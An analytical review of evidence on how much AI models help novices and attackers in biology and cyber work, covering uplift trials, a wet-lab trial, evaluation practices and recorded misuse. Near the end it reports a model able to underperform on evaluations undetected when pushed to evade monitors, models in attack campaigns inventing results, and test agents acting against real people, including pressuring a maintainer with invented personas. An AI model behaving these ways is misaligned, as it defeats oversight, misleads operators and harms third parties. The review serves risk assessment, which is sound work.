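Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. The control group could use the internet without AI features.

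Zhang and colleagues put novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a roughly 3.4-fold increase and a normalised gain of about 13%. The reported figure of 4.16 times the control group's accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported 17%. Applied to the same 5%, the confidence interval runs from about 12% to 27%.

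Novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. On one coding task the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another both groups scored zero. Four of the task sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The next table gives some of the comparisons.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Compared with | Their score |
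|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI | 5.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Experts | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI | 10.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Experts | 31.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Average model alone | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts | 32.5% |
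| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Best model alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |

The exception was Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which this task was based, and they suspect this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of AI's benefit in the other tasks may have come from finding the right expert knowledge, and people who already had that knowledge gained little from AI.

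The study also looked at safeguards. Among the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' restrictions.

### Why models alone often beat the people using them

On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A novice who copied all of that model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high as the group.

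Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants did not get the most out of the models. Most participants (80.5%) asked for a direct answer at some point, but 83.1% also tried to check what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Novices who check an answer without knowing the subject may reject a correct one, and they have little basis for choosing between conflicting answers. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

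The comparison is somewhat unfair to the novices because the researchers could use the answer key to identify the best model afterwards, whereas participants had to choose one without it. The novices scored about the same as the average model on the human pathogen questions and much higher on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam result has problems too, because the novices could use a web-searching model while the models tested alone answered from a single prompt, and a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

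The gap means that a trial can understate what a model could do for a more skilful user. People who learned when to rely on the model might score much higher with the same model. But copying the model's answers works well only on a test that gives credit for each answer separately. In a project where many steps all have to work, a model that was wrong half the time would almost certainly fail unless somebody could spot its mistakes. This is where a specialist, or guidance from one, might help most. The study can't show how much, because its experts worked without AI.

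### Which of the findings hold up

The claim that novices outperformed experts is the weakest, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to 90 minutes for the same type of question. Scores for novices without AI stayed largely flat as they worked, but experts know better where to look and might have used the extra time well. Experts led by 7 points on molecular biology and trailed by 5 and 10 points on the two other tests in the table, and all three gaps could change with equal time.

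The gap between novices with and without AI is much larger, so only a larger bias could explain it. Participants knew when they had AI, and those who alternated between conditions might have put in less effort without it. Most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist with a difficult question. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they also had little reason to cheat. Any cheating by the control group would have made the gap look smaller. Differences in effort could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of the rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology test.

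It is less clear how far the result applies to other people. The results for six of the eight task sets came from only ten participants, so their 206 questions cover the range of tasks better than the range of users. Two of the ten had studied computing, and some participants across the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which real novices might lack. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes the coding tasks, reports that people's scores on them varied considerably, probably with motivation, biological knowledge and coding ability. It warns that presenting the tasks as coding problems may have understated what human experts can do.

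### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test is now commonly used to assess biology risk. Its 279 questions come from virology experts and cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an AI model's results on the 107 questions that don't need images. It describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

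The Scale AI study counted an answer as correct only if it included every true statement from a list and no false ones, which produces lower scores than a school exam would. A person who judged each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get about 26% of such questions right, so the experts' score of 22.2% does not mean that they were ignorant of most of the subject. In an earlier comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their specialisms.

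Many people take these results as evidence that models have acquired tacit knowledge, which test writers do try to measure. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a separate set of questions whose answers should be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people in the field. All the models tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly uses questions about skills that people gain by doing the work.

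A written test can cover only the part of this knowledge that somebody has put into words. In Collins's terms, that can include tricks that experts keep to themselves and points they would not think to mention, but not what a learner has to see or feel, or what experts do without knowing how. The questions with images come closest to testing what an expert would notice by eye, but text-only versions of the tests omit them. Test-takers are also told that something has gone wrong, which a person at a laboratory bench has to notice unaided. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, suggests that strong results on written tests may overestimate how much models help in the laboratory.

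### Supplying expert material to models and people

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a project of AISI and SecureBio, tested how well AI agents could rebuild three AI tools used in biology. The agents received either the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the full paper with its supplements. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's on the same measure.

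For a protein-design tool, giving agents the full paper instead of just the abstract raised the average score from 84.5% to 92.2%, and all four agents improved. For a second tool, it made almost no difference (a fall of 1.1 points), probably because agents already scored close to the maximum with the abstract alone. Results for the third varied too much between attempts to show whether the full paper helped. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that a full paper may even hinder agents that follow the original method too closely when they have far less computing power. Overly elaborate Skills may have done similar harm in *SkillsBench*.

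The effect may be small mainly because of what the agents already knew, rather than because expert text has little value. The papers could have been in their training data, so the abstract may have been enough for them to recall the rest. In a smaller comparison, changing the harness shifted the results of two of the three agents by at most 1.6 points. The third, Kimi K3, fell from 71.9% to zero in one condition when moved from a simple loop to Claude Code, probably because it had trouble calling the tools.

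No published uplift trial or dangerous-capability test in biology appears to have given participants or models an expert-written workflow as a separate condition. OpenAI trained its participants to use GPT-4 but did not test the effect of the training, and RAND's experienced team brought its own skills. In the Scale AI study, both groups received the virology paper, but a research paper, though it contains expertise, is written to report a result rather than to guide someone through a task. *SkillsBench* found a large gain from Skills in natural science, but on ordinary scientific tasks, with agents working alone.

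Some relevant results may not be public. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

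## The laboratory trial and the dispute over hands-on skill

Written tests don't show whether a beginner with an AI model could do the physical work, and few researchers have tested this in a real laboratory. Most public studies have been small pilots or covered only short tasks. In one pilot, Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no bench experience attempted a short experiment, some with an AI reasoning model and others with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports this pilot, argues that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

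The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. The trial remains the best evidence on what beginners can do in a laboratory with AI but no teacher.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial with 153 participants. They were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four full-time working weeks in total.

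The trial consisted of a warm-up task in basic manual skill, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions except on safety. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

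Participants could not ask other people for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post questions. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Before the random assignment, all participants had four hours of general training in using language models. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

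| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the first core task comes close (P = 0.059). Participants with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 63%). But that analysis excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made.

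Most specialists had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the full sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

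### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the full sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

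The same few people seem to have succeeded at several tasks. In the AI group, 12 people completed the second core task and 14 completed the third. If success at the two were unrelated, about two people would have completed both, but four completed the whole sequence. The same calculation gives about two for the internet group, where five completed the sequence. A handful of unusually able people probably decided the main result, and chance determined how many landed in each group. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted who succeeded at the first core task, but earlier experience of biology or of language models did not.

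The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would detect about 90% of the time. With a control group success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, roughly one time in four.

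After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability of at least some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3. A modest benefit is thus more likely than none, and a very large one on a typical task is unlikely. These estimates assume that results on one task are informative about the others. That is reasonable for tasks that share basic skills, but it is hard to check with so few successes.

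Participants with AI also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last one of the second core task. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the steps come in sequence and a person who gets halfway through a task adds to several of the counts. The researchers put the probability that AI helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

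Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the data give some confidence that AI had no large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would require a bigger sample. More time might also have changed the result, because participants who had reached a late step when the trial ended may have been close to finishing or stuck at the hardest part.

### Recounting the failures on the second core task

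The second core task was the only one of the five on which the AI group did worse than the internet group. Participants first used a computer to choose the right items from a list and a suitable method for combining them, then moved on to the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, 60 people with AI requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most failures therefore appeared to happen during the hands-on work, where a lack of practical skill would matter most.

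A team from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had requested several items, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The team counted again, based on what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | Original coding | Recount |
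|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose correctly | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not separated | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Both columns show the same number of successes. The success rate nearly doubles because the recount excludes 27 people at the hands-on stage who were using the wrong items or method and could not have succeeded whatever their skill.

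The recount changes the breakdown of failures even more. Of the 65 people with AI who did not complete the task, 44 (about two-thirds) failed at the hands-on stage according to the original coding, but only 17 (about a quarter) did according to the recount. In the recount, another 31 had chosen the wrong items or an unworkable method, and the remaining 17 had never requested materials.

Nobody can know how those 31 people would have done with better advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. If they had succeeded 41% of the time, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77. But they might have done worse, because the 29 people who chose correctly were not a random sample. Those 29 may have been more careful or more able, which would also have helped them at the bench. If all 31 of the others would have failed there anyway, perfect advice would have added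 nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore write that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

Counting by the last attempt would also make the hands-on stage look easier than it was. Suppose a participant chose the right items, failed at the bench through poor technique, wrongly blamed the choice and switched to the wrong items. The recount would class this as a failure to choose correctly, so the bench failure would not count against the hands-on stage. Anyone who completed the task must have made a workable choice in a successful attempt, so every success would still count.

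Better choices on this one task also could not have transformed the main result, because only 14 people in the AI group (18%) completed the third core task. At most, those 14 could have completed the full sequence, unless the time saved had helped more people with the other tasks. Fourteen would still have been many more than the four who did.

The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. The models were also less reliable when participants asked vague or poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. On this reading, the trial measured faults in the mid-2025 models as well as a lasting shortage of manual skill.

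### Is laboratory skill quickly learned?

A week earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had set out SecureBio's wider argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from simple manual technique to a leading specialist's judgement. They arrange laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
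|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers. But they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills at the top, so biosecurity specialists should not count on inexperience to protect the public. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international engineering biology competition, and that amateurs work in community laboratories or at home.

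Most of these students had teachers, however, so the figures are stronger evidence that people can learn laboratory work with training than that they can learn it alone. The Active Site trial provides some of the missing evidence. Half of the internet-only group met the standard for the warm-up within about three days, without supervision. More than half completed the first core task, which depends on techniques that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Those results support SecureBio's position. More than 80% of the group did not complete the other two core tasks, but the trial lasted eight weeks, which is near the bottom of the range that Jia and colleagues give for learning a whole procedure.

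Brent and McKelvey go further than SecureBio and want analysts to stop assuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarizes their argument, they break this knowledge into separate abilities, each of which a model might be able to put into words. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who built a bomb using information from the internet. The Belfer Center at Harvard also expects AI to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" that once took decades to acquire.

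The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone. But his notes describe repeated problems that he had to solve himself, so he acquired practical know-how rather than doing without it. The case was also chosen because he succeeded, so it can't show how many people tried and failed. And his work was in chemistry rather than biology. Olvera notes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that a trace of contamination rarely matters in chemistry but can multiply in biology until it ruins the experiment.

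Olvera argues that biology is closer to a trade such as plumbing, which people learn by watching an experienced worker and failing many times under their guidance. For example, written instructions may tell a beginner to do something gently, but the beginner learns how gently only through practice. Olvera also cites the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both trained specialists and an estimated $1 billion but harmed nobody in its attempted anthrax attack.

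A reader with laboratory experience replied that most of this work needs only basic coordination and first-year university knowledge, and that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. The trial's results support the reader's view of manual technique. Olvera writes that students can need more than 50 attempts to master the most basic technique, but the participants who passed the warm-up took a median of five attempts with AI and eight without it. The standard for passing may have been lower than the one Olvera has in mind, since delicate work requires finer manual skill than a warm-up exercise can measure.

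Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose histories of weapons programmes stress the know-how that teams share, makes a different objection in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Instructions describe what worked in one place, and people elsewhere have to adapt them to their own equipment, supplies and skills. At the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, adaptation took three years, and the product differed from the original. In the SecureBio table, adapting a procedure takes months to years, so the two sides largely agree about the difficulty but disagree about whether an attacker would need to adapt one.

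Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that each stage of making a weapon calls for different expertise, and that a failure at any stage can ruin the rest. Secrecy makes this harder because it hampers learning and cooperation. The trial can't test these claims, because participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and attempted the core tasks as separate exercises. Its low success rates therefore understate the difficulty of a complete project. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, work full-time and ask other people for help.

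The recount partly supports both sides. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that beginners cannot tell when AI advice is wrong, and on the second core task many of them evidently couldn't. SecureBio takes the same mistakes as a sign that success will rise as models improve, since beginners don't need to spot errors that models no longer make. Better models would weaken the objection about wrong advice, but correct answers still would not supply manual skill or knowledge of local conditions.

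Forecasts made before the trial suggest some caution about specialists' views on how easy laboratory work is. The virologists' median prediction was that 30% of beginners would complete the core tasks with the internet alone, while the superforecasters predicted 8%. The actual figure was 6.6%. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be chance, but it fits the evidence that experts stop noticing the steps they carry out automatically. Jia and colleagues base their case partly on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they too may remember the early stages of learning as easier than they were.

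The UK government's AI testing body, UK AISI, found that beginners who have a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The article also reports that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. Both findings come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing. They contradict Active Site's results less directly than they seem to, because some novices in Active Site's trial also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without AI. The statement that novices can succeed does not measure uplift, because it gives neither their success rate nor that of a comparable group without AI.

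### What the trial can show about expert guidance

The participants had no teacher, but both groups could read experts' published methods and watch their demonstrations online. Both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The trial therefore measured what AI added to expertise that specialists had already made public. Video also shows some details that written instructions leave out, such as how a movement should look, which may have reduced the benefit of a chatbot's text.

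Neither group had guidance written by a specialist for these tasks, or a tool or workflow to check a choice before the hands-on work began, so comparing the groups cannot show the effect of such help. A trial of expert guidance would need to compare participants who have AI and the guidance with participants who have AI alone. It would also need a group with the guidance but no AI, because good instructions might help people directly. If the guidance raised success equally with and without AI, the measured uplift from AI would stay the same even though many more people succeeded.

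The failures suggest where such guidance might help. The 31 people who chose the wrong items or method failed at a step done entirely at a computer, which words or software can in principle cover. The 17 who failed despite workable choices may have needed practice or a demonstration, and written guidance would probably have helped them less. But these numbers don't show how many people in either group would have succeeded with an expert's help.

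Participants might also have done better if they had been more skilled at using AI. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to complete the first core task, so simply encouraging more use might achieve little. Specific advice on what to ask and how to check the answer could work better, but the trial did not test it.

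*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cautions against using its results to estimate the worst case, or the effect when "additional scaffolding and tools are built on top of LLMs". Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that a trial held soon after a model's release could underestimate the model, because other people may take months to develop tools that make it more useful. He also notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He would like to see such trials about twice a year, but this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

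Newer models still have trouble with some of the judgement that SecureBio regards as a real barrier. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The scores are low partly because the developers reworked any task that a model passed too easily. Agents might also sometimes have lost marks for decisions that were as good as the laboratory's.

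The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. This gives some support to the idea that a little expert guidance could considerably improve agents' performance, at least in planning. But a hint is easy to write when the decision's outcome is already known. An expert writing guidance in advance would have to anticipate which decisions the agent would get wrong.

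## What published evaluation reports and recorded misuse show

Researchers can measure what expert help adds in an experiment because they control what each model receives. Readers of a published capability claim rely on the evaluator's description of the test, which often leaves out what help the model had.

### What academic papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* measured how much academic papers disclose. It searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of the 112,303 records it found, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

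An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and used a fixed form to record which models the paper tested, which settings it reported, and whether its conclusion was about those models or about AI in general. The model also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that the researchers could get in usable form. Two people independently coded a sample to check the model's judgements.

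| Detail of the test | Share of full-text papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

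Many papers do not identify the model precisely. The audit classed the best model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those 810 used the name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT", so the auditors had to assume a version. Papers in leading medical journals identify the model more often. *Frontier Lag* cites a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 such papers, of which 96.9% gave the model version. Only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

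About half the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI in general. Yet the best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index, a gap of almost a full generation of models. This lag is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, so the researchers usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points, but their authors may also have been more careful.

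The researchers also expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to have used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that outdated models explain why some papers report failure and others success.

One illustration in the audit lowers a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as weaker scaffolding and no tools. It can't show how much of the fall comes from the scaffold, because only three of the nine steps use direct measurements, and each of those also involves switching to an older model.

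The audit covers ordinary applied research, not tests of dangerous capabilities, which usually come from developers and specialist evaluators. A missing detail doesn't prove that the testers made little effort, since they may have used several tools without mentioning them. The audit's proposed remedy is a 13-item checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim and whether reasoning was on. These would take about two sentences to report. But a paper could include all three without describing its scaffold, so the optional items matter more for assessing expert help.

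### Which failures an evaluator should fix

Disclosure is useful only if evaluators have made a reasonable effort. They have had a written procedure for this since 2024. Under it, they start with the strongest available version of the model and the best available scaffold, including a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. They improve the agent on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, then sort the remaining failures by whether more effort would fix them.

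| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then accept any failures that remain |
| A fix for one task could cause trouble on others | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it in the test, or work on it in practice and accept what remains |

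The second row includes failures caused by a lack of specialist knowledge or task-specific advice, as well as failures where the ideal tools would take a lot of work to build. Only advice that would help on every task counts as a simple fix. An evaluator could therefore follow the procedure and still miss a gain from expert help as large as the one Singer and colleagues got from specialist software.

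The final declaration partly makes up for this. Evaluators must state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one. If that team includes specialists, it may find what the first team missed. The three categories began as informed guesses, and no experiments had shown that failures divide this way.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) links how developers test their models to who might misuse them. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its chapter on the most capable models commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation. This includes matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and the scaffolds and tools that the developers expect people to use with the model. Under this rule, a developer worried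 about well-resourced attackers would find it hard to justify leaving specialist software out of its tests, since such attackers could build it.

Outside readers learn less under the code. Developers send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore learn exactly how a developer built its scaffold, even if those details are never published.

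### What OpenAI and an outside assessor disclose

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are the main public source on how developers test for dangerous capabilities. A card useful for judging the effect of expert help would state who wrote the scaffold, how much effort they put in and how much the scaffold added to the score. Recent reports on OpenAI's models include some of this information.

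OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations behind its High and Critical ratings from additional assessments included for information. Extracts in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show that some of the newer biology exercises include useful detail about their conditions.

In one exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive information from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. The experts concluded that the model showed "weakness" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

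That finding applies to the actor OpenAI chose to represent. The two scientists knew enough to guide the model in detail, but their instructions kept them from doing so, so their verdict is weak evidence about what a specialist could get from the model. The exercise also did not fully test what a beginner could do, because experts judged the output, and a beginner might not recognise a good idea or reject a bad one.

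In another exercise, Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, but nobody steered the model once a run had started. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on this test.

The task itself can also supply expertise. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model is unlikely to have already seen the answers. The model receives a hypothesis with the experimental context and estimates how likely the experiment is to support it. It doesn't have to come up with the hypothesis, which may be the part of real research that needs a specialist.

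The Critical rating for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again assumes suitable tools and access, but that wording alone doesn't indicate how much of the capability depends on them. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets. Astra's success shows that the help it had was sufficient, but the earlier models' failure could mean that they needed more, so details of the help matter more for interpreting the failure.

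Even with a complete description of the scaffold, a low score would still be open to some doubt. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better at respecting safety boundaries than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, not that it habitually does. Scores can also be wrong because of ordinary testing mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test.

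Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearer about its network tests. It showed that they were run without Incalmo, specialist software by Singer and colleagues, but not what Incalmo would have added.

Outside assessors can fill some of the gaps. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. Its technical report describes them in detail and compares the assessment with AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent evaluators.

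Good elicitation takes time. SecureBio had the model for 18 days before its final report, and OpenAI changed the configurations partway through that period.

SecureBio also explains which versions it tested, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards. On one test of dangerous requests, an early version without OpenAI's external filters refused only 2.1% of the time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If refusals were counted as failures, the updated version would appear to have no ability on this test. SecureBio avoided this problem on its knowledge tests by leaving refusals out of the scores. The early version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio notes that such scores do not measure the help available to the public, who use the model with its safeguards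 on.

### Expert help in recorded misuse

Some attackers have already supplied the kind of help that many tests leave out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and built the software that directed the model. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators also had to check the model's results, because it sometimes exaggerated or invented them.

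The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the activity the model carried out, not how much it contributed to the success. A small amount of skilled work can decide the outcome, as Incalmo's design often did in the Carnegie Mellon experiments. The spies' own software may have mattered as much as Incalmo's design did, or the model may have done nearly as well with ordinary tools.

In an earlier case, which Anthropic described in August 2025, the operator of an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations gave Claude Code a standing file of preferred methods. The file had much the same role as a Skill, which suggests that giving models written guidance is realistic in at least some cyber tests.

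Investigators can't tell from either case how much the expert guidance or the model added. To measure the effect of the guidance, they would need to see the same model attack similar targets without it, and to measure uplift from AI, they would need to see the same people work without the model. They have neither comparison and can't run one afterwards.

Recorded cases are also a poor sample of misuse. A developer can report only the misuse it notices on its own service. Careful groups may escape detection or run a model on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. Failed attempts may leave too little evidence for anyone to report. The cases therefore can't show how often skilled or unskilled attackers succeed.

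### The cost of realistic testing

Evaluators who want to represent such attackers need to give models realistic tools and freedom to act, but this can let agents act outside the test. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It found that agents working on a simulated network had also acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

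AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. Agents went beyond the test in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

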